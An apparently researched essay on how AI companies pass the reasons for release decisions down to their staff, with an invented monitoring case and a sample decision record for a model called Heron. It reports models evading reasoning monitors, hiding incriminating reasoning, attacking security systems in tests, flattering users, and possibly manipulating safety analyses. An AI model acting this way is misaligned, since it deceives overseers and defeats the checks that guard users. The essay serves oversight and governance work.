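# Passing on the reasons for safety-relevant release decisions inside AI companies and other organisations

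## Who takes a release decision and who has to carry it out

At companies that build advanced AI models, a few executives decide whether to sell each new model, hold it back or offer it only to some customers. Specialists who have tested the model's capabilities and safeguards advise them. Researchers and engineers, often several levels below the executives, then have to carry out the decision and may not be told the reasons for it. Makers of other hazardous products divide the work in much the same way. Most research on how organisations pass reasons down the hierarchy comes from factories, industrial plants, ships and armies.

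In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company looks after a monitoring system, a set of programs that read what a model is doing and raise an alarm if it seems to be attacking a computer or evading its controls. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its own monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covers. The engineer's manager asks her to halve the cost. She could check a random half of the sessions, check only the last steps of every session, or run the checks in cheap overnight batches, so that alarms come hours late. Any of these changes might remove the feature that persuaded the company the model was safe enough to release, and she can't tell from her instructions whether it would. Her manager can't tell her either, because his director told him to cut the bill and keep monitoring in place, which all of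 her options do.

### The decision, its reasons and the published justification

A release decision is a decision to release, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI model or other hazardous product. The decision-makers are the people with authority over the release, such as a chief executive, a safety committee or a board. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, test, deploy and monitor the product, and a manager is anyone between them and the decision-makers. The reasons are the evidence, assumptions, trade-offs and values the decision was actually based on. They often include release conditions, which must stay true for the release to remain justified, such as a minimum rate at which a monitor catches attacks.

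A release decision, the reasons for it and the justification a company publishes afterwards are easy to confuse. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026, which involved a delay and then a restricted release, helps to separate them. On 7 August the company announced that it would slow the model's development and delay its release because, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. "Critical" is the top danger level in OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and what must hold before a release. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach that level and that its safeguards were now good enough. Two days later it released the model, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced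 cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI gave its justification in public posts. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, added that OpenAI would monitor all of Astra's work with tools. It also admitted that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which the monitors read.

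These posts may give reasons faithfully, but they leave some out. OpenAI did not state in either post the refusal rate below which it would have delayed again, or how much weight its executives put on the monitors once they knew of the weakness. Somebody settled those questions before the release, if only by implication, and the engineer with the monitoring bill would need the answers.

Knowing the policy doesn't always help people outside a decision understand it. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Its announcements of 18 August and 1 September did not mention the halting clause. Continuing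 to train was probably consistent with the clause, since in August the company had only failed to rule out the Critical level. But an employee who had read the clause and saw training jobs still running would have had to guess that this was the reason.

### How three companies decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires every model within its scope to go through automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it has not, or that it needs further study, for instance by outside experts or in a laboratory. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and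 how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes extra safeguards or different terms of release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation and rationale to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group cannot block a release. The leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

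The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Relying on that report, the technology news site TNW wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the work had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and for cyber. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that each subject has a lead, but they differ over whether that arrangement still amounts to a preparedness team.

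On paper, no named team ever decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold, although TNW wrote that one used to. The framework leaves that decision to the Safety Advisory Group and the release decision to the chief executive, and neither account mentions a change to those roles. It is harder to judge how splitting the work affects the passing on of reasons. As TNW allows, the split puts the risk analysis next to the engineering, and a cyber lead who sits among the people running a safeguard can explain it to them directly. But the monitor in the invented case guards against more than one kind of harm, so its engineer might now need to ask several leads. People also take their knowledge of the reasons with them when they move. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, now works on self-improving AI, and the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July.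 Unless they wrote their reasons down at the time, in what is usually called a decision record, their successors have to reconstruct them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Company specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members.

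At Anthropic, two executives normally have the final say, and the board and the Trust are told afterwards. But when the argument for release relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic therefore requires more people's consent for this type of reason than for others.

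The route is much harder to trace at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent on governance, against 49 for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. The researchers found that its framework refers to governance review without identifying who carries it out. They also judged that most of the twelve frameworks leave unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. As they point out, the scores measure written commitments, and a company may have a clear procedure that it has not published. The Google DeepMind score therefore shows only that a reader of its 2025 framework could not tell who decides. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten or added to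 their frameworks since the study.

### Who must hear the reasons

The companies' texts are most specific about informing people above the decision-makers and people outside the company. Anthropic sends its board the whole report without being asked, while OpenAI promises its board committee "visibility into processes" and leaves it to ask for more.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, requires them to give their frameworks to a regulator, the EU AI Office. A Californian law requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaches its own framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. In it, the company promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable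 conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For models under the EU Act, it also promises to update its report on the model when it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. This documentation comes very close to a list of release conditions, but OpenAI does not specify which employees will see it.

Companies also owe the public some explanation. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision", though it may summarise or redact this to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and acknowledges each redaction. Axios reported that OpenAI also told the US government about the Astra delay, and a White House official said the company did so voluntarily.

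The two companies treat staff differently. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Employees therefore need to know that they can ask. The summary does not include the chief executive's own reasons. If the chief executive overruled the group, the summary would explain the rejected recommendation, and the employee would have to turn to the public announcement for the leadership's reasoning.

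Anthropic goes much further, sharing the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. The report must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks and describe the safeguards in place. If practice later departs from that description, Anthropic must either bring it back into line or track and report noteworthy changes. An engineer who wants to spend less on a monitor could look up how the company has described it and learn that a change needs reporting. Employees can also ask informally whether something might breach the policy, an option that Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes.

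Anthropic's staff still receive a long document on a fixed timetable, not with each release. A markedly more capable model gets its own analysis when Anthropic deploys it, but for a smaller release the reasons may arrive months after the engineers have done the work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's provisions for informing staff give managers no role, so neither company asks them to connect a passage in a report with an engineer's task. Researchers have also paid the matter little attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys the field's unresolved questions stage by stage but leaves out communication and consultation to keep the scope manageable.

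### What technical staff need the reasons for

For much routine work, a precise release condition will do more good than an hour of background. If someone had told the engineer to check every session and raise alarms within thirty minutes, she would have known which savings to refuse. But she also needs to know the reasons, so that she can handle cases nobody foresaw when writing the instructions.

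OpenAI requires monitoring for training and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Suppose a team trains a small model to imitate Astra, and it turns out less capable than Sol overall but nearly as good as Astra at breaking into systems. The wording of the rule does not cover this model, but anyone who knows that OpenAI added the extra requirement for Astra because of its skill at cyberattacks will see that the small model needs monitoring too. Staff do not always have time to ask. When OpenAI's system raises a highest-priority alarm, the safety, security and research teams have thirty minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

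Staff who know the reasons for a release can also notice when an assumption behind it has failed. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work only as long as that reasoning reveals the model's misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. If alarms fall by half after an update, an engineer might take this as a sign of better behaviour. If she knows that the release relied on readable reasoning, she will want to find out whether the model has stopped writing things down. Ziosi and colleagues argue that published documentation such as model cards, the short fact sheets that accompany AI models, is so uneven in quality that safety teams and auditors cannot tell whether a practice still operates under the assumptions it was designed for. The EU duty to update a model's report runs into the same problem.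 A company can respond to a failed justification only if someone notices the failure, and the people best placed to notice are often technical staff who never saw the justification.

Staff also need to know the reasons for a release decision so that they can direct their objections at something it depended on. An engineer who protests that Astra can evade the monitors would be telling OpenAI's executives something they have already published. They describe the model's training to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Evidence that undermines the tests of its behaviour would concern them far more, but an engineer who had such evidence might keep it to herself if she believed that monitoring was the main protection.

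### What a manager needs in order to pass on a reason

Most technical staff will not read a Risk Report to find the two paragraphs that concern them. They will ask their manager, who can answer only if four things are true.

To pass on the reason for a decision, a manager must have been told it, be allowed to repeat it, and understand it well enough to answer questions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees that managers are told. They have the same access as other employees, which at OpenAI means filing a request. At Anthropic, one employee may have read the unredacted report while colleagues on the same team have only the redacted one, so a manager could know why a safeguard matters and have to withhold part of the explanation. A manager who can only repeat that monitoring is "a key part of the safety argument" won't be able to answer when the engineer asks whether monitoring half the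 sessions would be enough.

The manager also has to be willing to pass on the reasons. A manager who argued against the release, or who expects a long dispute with the team over it, may find it easier to pass on only the instruction. A company can make rules about who hears a reason and who may repeat it. But whether the manager understands the reasons and is willing to share them depends much more on how the decision-makers briefed the manager, and on whether they gave any reasons at all.

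## Writing down the reasons and settling who may read them

Before a release, decision-makers argue in meetings, chat threads and the margins of drafts, and each can leave with a different idea of the reasons for the decision. If nobody writes the reasons down, a manager who asks two of them why the company released the model may get two sincere but different answers. A decision record sets down one account while the people who decided can still correct each other. Ziosi and colleagues left recording out of their survey of AI risk management too, but operators of nuclear and chemical plants have long experience of what a record should contain.

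### What nuclear and chemical plants write down

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, published its *Safety Culture Common Language* in 2014. It lists 40 attributes of a healthy safety culture, developed in four workshops that NRC staff, the industry and members of the public held between 2011 and 2013. Under one attribute, "Basis for Decisions", leaders should communicate the basis for operational and organisational decisions in good time. In the document's five examples, leaders promptly tell people the expected outcomes, potential problems, planned contingencies and abort criteria for important operational decisions. They share information widely and periodically check that people have understood it. They take steps to avoid decisions that send an unintended or conflicting message, and they encourage questions from anyone who doesn't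 understand the basis for a decision. Executives and senior managers also explain why they allocate resources as they do, including the implications for nuclear safety.

Abort criteria are the conditions under which operators will stop. Leaders announce them before the work begins, when stopping is still easy to discuss. Release conditions serve the same purpose for an AI model. The example about resources applies to the engineer whose manager told her to halve the cost of monitoring. By the NRC's standard, her executives would have to explain to her what the saving meant for safety. The list isn't binding, though, and agreement among workshop panellists is weaker evidence than a comparison of plants that do these things with plants that don't.

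Paragraph (l) of the US process-safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers whose plants handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Before any change, they must address its technical basis, its impact on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, the time it needs and who has to authorise it. They must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up. Swapping a part for an equivalent one is exempt. By that test, replacing a model's misuse filter with a smaller, faster one would be a change, and a signature alone would not justify it.

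Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who spent much of his career studying why companies repeat their accidents, advised writing the reason for each instruction beside it. People who remember an accident retire, and newcomers who find the resulting rule a nuisance will drop it unless they can see the explanation. At an AI company, the equivalent place is often a configuration file, next to the line that sets a filter's threshold. An engineer about to lower the threshold will see a two-line comment there, even if she has never opened the company's decision records.

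### The items in a usable record

A record should first state the claim that has to be true for the decision to be right. "The model is safe" is too vague for anyone to disprove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 divides its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend, into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reader who doubts one claim can work out how much of the case depends on it.

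The evidence comes next, with the date, the model version and how far each result supports the claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk from automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of more AI, as "very low". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this rating. Part of the support was a survey of staff on how they used the model, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. Readers of the published report could not judge the framing, but METR could because Anthropic had sent it the list of questions in a separate non-public document, as METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

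Assumptions are what the decision-makers believed without having shown it to be true. Authors often leave them out because they seem too obvious to mention. The August report comes close to listing them under the heading of limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might notice that they are being tested more often than Anthropic thinks. An engineer who has read that list will know to report it when a model remarks that its task looks artificial.

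The record should also include the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. Otherwise the next person with a budget problem will propose the cheapest of them again, believing it is new. The record should include dissent too, because an overruled objection is a prediction about what might go wrong, and staff can watch for it. Anthropic's policy sets out at length what a Risk Report must contain, from the threats considered to the plans for monitoring them, but includes neither rejected options nor dissent. Colleagues' criticism goes to the executives and the board, so most staff see the conclusion but not the objections to it.

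Decision-makers usually describe the remaining risk in words, which can be hard to use. In February Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". These summaries may be fair, but someone deciding whether to weaken a safeguard needs to know what kind of failure the company has accepted and roughly how often it expects one.

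Release conditions need a scope, a way of measuring them and, where there is one, a number. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, citing the August Risk Report, that the company had run these chats without the filters over eleven months. Whatever the cause, the case suggests that a condition such as "the filter stays on" should state whom it covers. If the record doesn't mention contractors, every team that gives them access will decide for itself whether the condition applies to them.

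The last item is a list of what would reopen the decision. If a release condition is broken, somebody has to act at once, but other events only call for a second look. The NRC expects leaders to re-evaluate earlier operational decisions when new facts cast doubt on them. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for models that the company starts using internally between two Risk Reports. The next report must discuss how the company decided to use them and whether those decisions still appear reasonable. Both provisions leave it to leaders to notice the new facts, but if the record lists in advance the kinds of facts that matter, an engineer can notice them.

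### One page for an invented model

Suppose a company releases a chat model called Heron. A second, smaller model acts as a filter, reading each conversation and blocking replies that would help someone break into a computer system. The decision record fits on a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Heron to all customers on 4 May, without tools. The chief executive decided, on the safety committee's advice. |
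| Claim | The filter blocks nearly all harmful replies before the customer sees them. |
| Evidence | On 28 April the filter blocked 960 of 1,000 test attacks (96%). Six specialists wrote the attacks, all in English. |
| Assumptions | An attacker gets three tries, because the company suspends an account after the third blocked reply. Real attackers are no more skilled than the six specialists. |
| Options rejected | A stricter filter blocked 98% but refused one in twelve ordinary security questions. Selling only to vetted customers would have reduced the risk further, but the chief executive judged the remaining risk too small to justify it. |
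| Remaining risk | About 4 attempts in 100 succeed, so about 1 attacker in 9 gets a harmful reply within three tries. The company accepts this because such a reply saves a skilled attacker time and does not make a beginner dangerous. At a 92% rate it would be 2 in 9, the most the company will accept. |
| Dissent | The head of testing wanted to wait three weeks for attacks in other languages. The chief executive chose to release first and have those tests by 1 June. |
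| Release conditions | The filter blocks more than 92% of test attacks, allowing for sampling error. Staff measure this monthly and before any change to the filter. The filter covers all traffic, including contractors. |
| What reopens the decision | The approval lapses if Heron gains any new tool, such as web browsing. The committee looks again if tests in another language fall below 92% or if the rule on suspending accounts changes. |

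The reason for the threshold is that a fall in the block rate from 96 to 92 per cent doubles the share of attacks that get through, from 4 in 100 to 8. If each try succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one success in three tries rises from about 11.5 per cent (1 − 0.96³) to about 22 per cent (1 − 0.92³). An attacker with ten tries would succeed about a third of the time even against the original filter, so the rule on suspending accounts matters about as much as the filter does. Real attackers learn from each blocked reply, so their true chances of success are higher.

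Heron's filter delays every reply by 0.6 seconds, and the product team asks an engineer to cut that in half. She builds three versions. The first uses a smaller filter, which blocks 930 of the 1,000 test attacks. The second lets the reply start to appear while the filter is still reading, and it flags 960 attacks, the same as before. The third uses a small filter to let plainly harmless conversations through and sends the rest to the full filter, and it blocks 952.

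Without the record, she knows only that she was asked to speed up the filter without making it much worse. The version that shows replies early seems to have no downside, because it is the fastest and its score hasn't changed, so she ships it. From then on, the filter flags attacks only after the attackers have read the replies. A more anxious colleague might refuse every change and keep customers waiting unnecessarily.

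With the record, she drops the early-reply version as soon as she reads the claim, which requires the filter to block a reply before the customer sees it. The smaller filter scored 93 per cent, above the required 92. But a test of 1,000 attacks has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so the true rate might be 91.4 per cent, and she can't show that the filter meets the condition. The two-stage version clears 92 per cent comfortably, and she can ship it without asking anyone. If the product team wants Heron to browse the web the following month, she knows that the approval lapses however well the filter scores, because the specialists tested only attacks that a customer types in, and a web page can contain instructions nobody tested.

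If engineers keep tuning the filter against the same 1,000 attacks, its score will rise but it won't protect any better, so the testers need to hold some attacks back. The page also can't include conditions for dangers its writers haven't thought of.

### A record OpenAI could have used

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and published an account of the decision in early May. Before launch, the automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to support the testers' concern, and it released the update because users had reacted well.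 It later called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could in future block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

A record in the form used for Heron would have listed the users' approval as evidence and the testers' unease as dissent. Whoever wrote it would also have had to state the assumption connecting the approval to the claim, something like "if users prefer the update, it is better for them". The weakness of that assumption is fairly easy to see once it is written down, because people tend to like flattery. The trial could not have been evidence against the testers' worry, since a flattering model would also have done well in it.

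It is less clear that this would have changed the outcome. By its own account OpenAI knew about the testers' unease and weighed it, and people can write down a weak assumption and still accept it. A record would probably have helped more after the launch. With an entry such as "some testers find the tone wrong and can't say why; withdraw if users complain of flattery", the staff who read complaints would have known what to look for and had grounds for acting on a few dozen messages. A dated record would also let someone check the company's statement that its testers had not specifically raised sycophancy before the release. Outsiders have only an explanation that OpenAI wrote after it knew the outcome.

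### Reasons written later, and reasons nobody understands

Knowing the outcome distorts any later explanation of a decision, even an honest one. Thin reasons look sufficient if nothing has gone wrong, and if something has, the people who had doubts remember them as firmer than they were. The NRC's list includes a warning against rationalising assumptions to get a task finished, which is at least as tempting once the task is done. A simple remedy is for the decision-makers to date the original explanation and leave it unchanged, with later comments added underneath and dated separately. When no original exists, a reconstruction still helps if it is labelled as one, for example, "put together in September from e-mails, by someone who was not at the meeting".

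A record written on the day can also mislead. People who expect colleagues, regulators or a court to read their words may write down the respectable reasons and leave out that a rival plans to launch the following week. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by bringing some competitive reasons into the record. If the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing its models with competitors' models, it must describe the comparison and explain how it factored into the risk assessment.

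AI models add a newer difficulty because they can draft a long, fluent safety argument faster than anyone can read it. Suppose a model writes forty pages on why Heron is safe, and the chief executive signs them after reading only the summary. The decision then depends on trust in the model that wrote them. The forty pages may be correct, but a manager who uses them to answer an engineer's question will be guessing, and so will the chief executive.

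Anthropic has considered part of this problem. It warns in its policy that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being able to deceive. In that case, it recommends that developers across the industry hold such analyses to very high standards of evidence and allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated them, though it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. The August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment. A model used as an extra critic may well catch errors that tired colleagues miss, but it becomes a problem if it replaces the people who have to answer for the argument.

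A model can reasonably compile the evidence from the test logs while the decision-makers write the claim, the assumptions and the remaining risk themselves. Whoever signs should be able to explain, without help, why the limit is 92 per cent and not 90. If a model supplied part of the argument, the record can include that fact as evidence, along with who checked it and which parts they checked. An engineer who later finds a flaw will then know how far to trust the rest.

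### Grounds for keeping parts of it back

Some readers should not see the full record. Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting a Risk Report. The same grounds apply to a single decision record, and some expire much sooner than others.

Hazardous details stay sensitive the longest. The 40 test attacks that got past Heron's filter are instructions for defeating it, and almost nobody outside the testing and filter teams needs them. Details of security and monitoring are harder to restrict, because the engineers who run a safeguard have to know its weak points. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that such information could help misaligned models, as well as human adversaries, evade the safeguards. If a company's models search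 internal documents as part of their work, the model under discussion may read the record. A full record that describes what the monitors miss should therefore be stored where those models can't open it.

Keeping safeguards secret can also leave their flaws undiscovered. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems after the company let him spend three weeks attacking part of them.

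Market sensitivity justifies keeping a decision secret only until the company announces it. A decision to delay an important model can move a company's share price, and staff who hear of it early are not allowed to trade on it. This will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public, which Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Once the company has announced the delay, it can share the reasons the same day.

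Legal privilege is easy to overuse. Under US law it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so the fact that Heron's filter misses 4 per cent of attacks can come out in court whether or not a lawyer was copied in. Lawyers may still prefer that nobody write "we accept that one attacker in nine will succeed", and a company worried about such sentences may mark the whole record as privileged. It then can't circulate the record without risking the protection, so the engineers can't see the release conditions. Keeping the legal advice in a separate memo avoids most of this.

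Competition is the reason companies cite most readily for redacting, and outsiders can't easily assess it. Details of how a model works or what speeds up research could help rivals, but they could also embarrass the company, and a reader who sees only the redaction can't tell which. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries and confidential channels can't fully remove the worry about reputation.

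### From a few black bars to most of the evidence

Anthropic's redactions over about a year show that the same practice can turn out differently. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) cut passages that could increase the risk of misuse, or that were commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing. Its technical employees and METR could read the missing text, and the company asked METR to comment on the cuts. METR (2025) found them justified on balance and accurately marked in the published version.

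The February 2026 report lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can't tell what the appendix covers, but they know it exists, which they wouldn't if the report had left it out without notice.

In August 2026 the problem was the wording of Anthropic's public Risk Report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the factor might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

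The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets one of its thresholds at a doubling of the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. KSL reported that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "about 2, possibly more" are both defensible readings of 1.97, but someone who hears only the first will think the threshold was further off than it was. Unlike a visible redaction, a sentence reworded this way gives readers no sign that anything is missing.

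METR published a larger study the same day. From mid-August to late October, it had examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

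The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that in a small number of cases Anthropic had withheld relevant information from it as too sensitive. METR's roughly 15 interviews with key staff also excluded some topics. The information therefore fell into three groups: what Anthropic kept from METR, what METR read but could not publish, and what the public received.

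Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the access. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which runs to about 100 pages.

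McCandlish's argument is a serious reason to leave facts out of the public version, since rivals read it. It is a much weaker reason to keep those facts from Anthropic's own staff, who are supposed to help the company go faster and already know much of what drives the speed-up. The remaining worry is that employees may leak the facts or take them to a new job. As a compromise, Anthropic limits who can read the unredacted Risk Report, and its policy relies on those employees to object if they think the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge the risk.

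### Shorter versions and honest refusals

Charnock and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of detail. The public gets high-level or redacted summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties get the sensitive detail through secure channels. Companies can also replace raw figures with normalised ones or delay publication briefly. A company can limit access to its internal records in the same way. The full record on Heron, with the 40 successful attacks attached, would go to the decision-makers, the testing team and the engineers responsible for the filter. Everyone else who builds or runs Heron, and every manager between them and the chief executive, would get the single page. The public might learn that the company tested the filter against expert attackers, that a small share of attacks still succeeds and that the approval covers a model without tools.

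What to cut first depends on the reader. Outsiders want to check the company's judgement, so they lose most when the evidence is cut, and METR's assessment left them with conclusions they had to take on trust. Technical staff can work for a long time without the evidence, but they need the release conditions, the assumptions and the list of what reopens the decision. If one of the assumptions is itself secret, the staff version can still include a note such as "a further assumption concerns how we store logs; ask the security lead before changing it". The security lead can then say whether a proposed change affects the assumption without explaining why, and a few such answers reveal very little.

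Shortening a record also tends to make it more optimistic, as the August report showed. Someone who has read the full record should therefore check whether readers of each shorter version would act differently from readers of the full one. For Heron, "the filter blocks 96 per cent of attacks" fails that check if it leaves out that the specialists wrote every attack in English, because an engineer launching the model in Brazil would be more confident than the evidence allows.

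Managers need permission to say that they know the reason for a decision but may not share it. Suppose an engineer asks why the limit is 92 per cent. If her manager says "I don't know", they should both look for someone who does, and if nobody does, the decision-makers must fill the gap in the record. If her manager says "I know, but I may not say", she learns that a reason exists, that somebody has examined it and that she should not treat the limit as arbitrary. A manager who says "I don't know" to protect a secret makes a well-founded limit look like a guess, and the engineer may reasonably start to argue for moving it.

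METR negotiated with Anthropic for the right to reveal that it was withholding something. A company can give its managers the same right in one sentence of policy, but it will need an exception for cases where admitting to a secret would give it away. METR had a similar problem, since some of its redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. If a manager answers "I can't discuss that" only when a launch is in trouble, the answer reveals the trouble. For release dates, and anything else that could move a share price, the safe course is to give the same refusal every time, including when there is nothing to hide.

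## Briefing managers, and what happens when they get a decision without its reasons

A manager may have permission to explain a decision but be unable to, because the decision-makers passed down the instruction without the reasons. Fritz Roethlisberger, a professor of human relations at Harvard, wrote in 1945 about managers in this position, the foremen who directly supervised workers in mass-production factories. Talking About Organizations' *Foreman*, a podcast episode about his article, recounts that foremen answered to a growing number of administrators, had less and less freedom to make decisions, and took the blame for problems they couldn't control. They learned to describe the shop floor to their superiors in ways that avoided criticism. Roethlisberger called this "double talk" and thought foremen were both its masters and its victims.

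Roethlisberger analysed the problems of the foreman's job and didn't compare foremen who received explanations with foremen who didn't. But his account suggests why decision-makers may never learn that an instruction was unclear. A manager used to sending only comfortable news upwards won't readily tell a director, "I don't understand why we're doing this," so the director hears no questions and concludes that everyone understood.

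### How subsidiary managers responded to head office

Multinational companies depend on the managers of their national subsidiaries, who are senior, far from head office and able to quietly ignore instructions. In *Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance*, Kim and Mauborgne (1993) studied whether these managers carry out decisions more fully when they think head office has treated them fairly. Their *Making Global Strategies Work*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a longer account of the project.

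In interviews, 63 subsidiary presidents from 19 multinationals told Kim and Mauborgne that pay, monitoring and punishment got only the minimum out of managers and were easy to get around. The presidents kept returning to how head office made decisions. They wanted it to know local conditions, discuss decisions with them, treat subsidiaries consistently, let them challenge its views and explain its final decisions. Kim and Mauborgne called these five things "due process".

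They then sent a questionnaire to 195 subsidiary managers within six weeks of the companies' yearly strategic decisions, and 142 answered. Ten months later they asked those 142 how fully they had carried out the decisions, and 119 answered. The researchers split the managers by whether they reported more or less due process than average and whether they found the decisions more or less favourable to their own unit than average.

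| Average score, from 1 to 7 | Unfavourable decisions, little due process | Unfavourable decisions, much due process | Favourable decisions, little due process | Favourable decisions, much due process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in head office | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Carrying out what head office required | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Effort beyond what it required | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

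Due process was associated with greater trust, most of all among managers who had received bad news. Extra effort also rose with due process, by about the same amount whether or not managers liked the decisions. An AI company needs that extra effort from whoever manages a safeguard.

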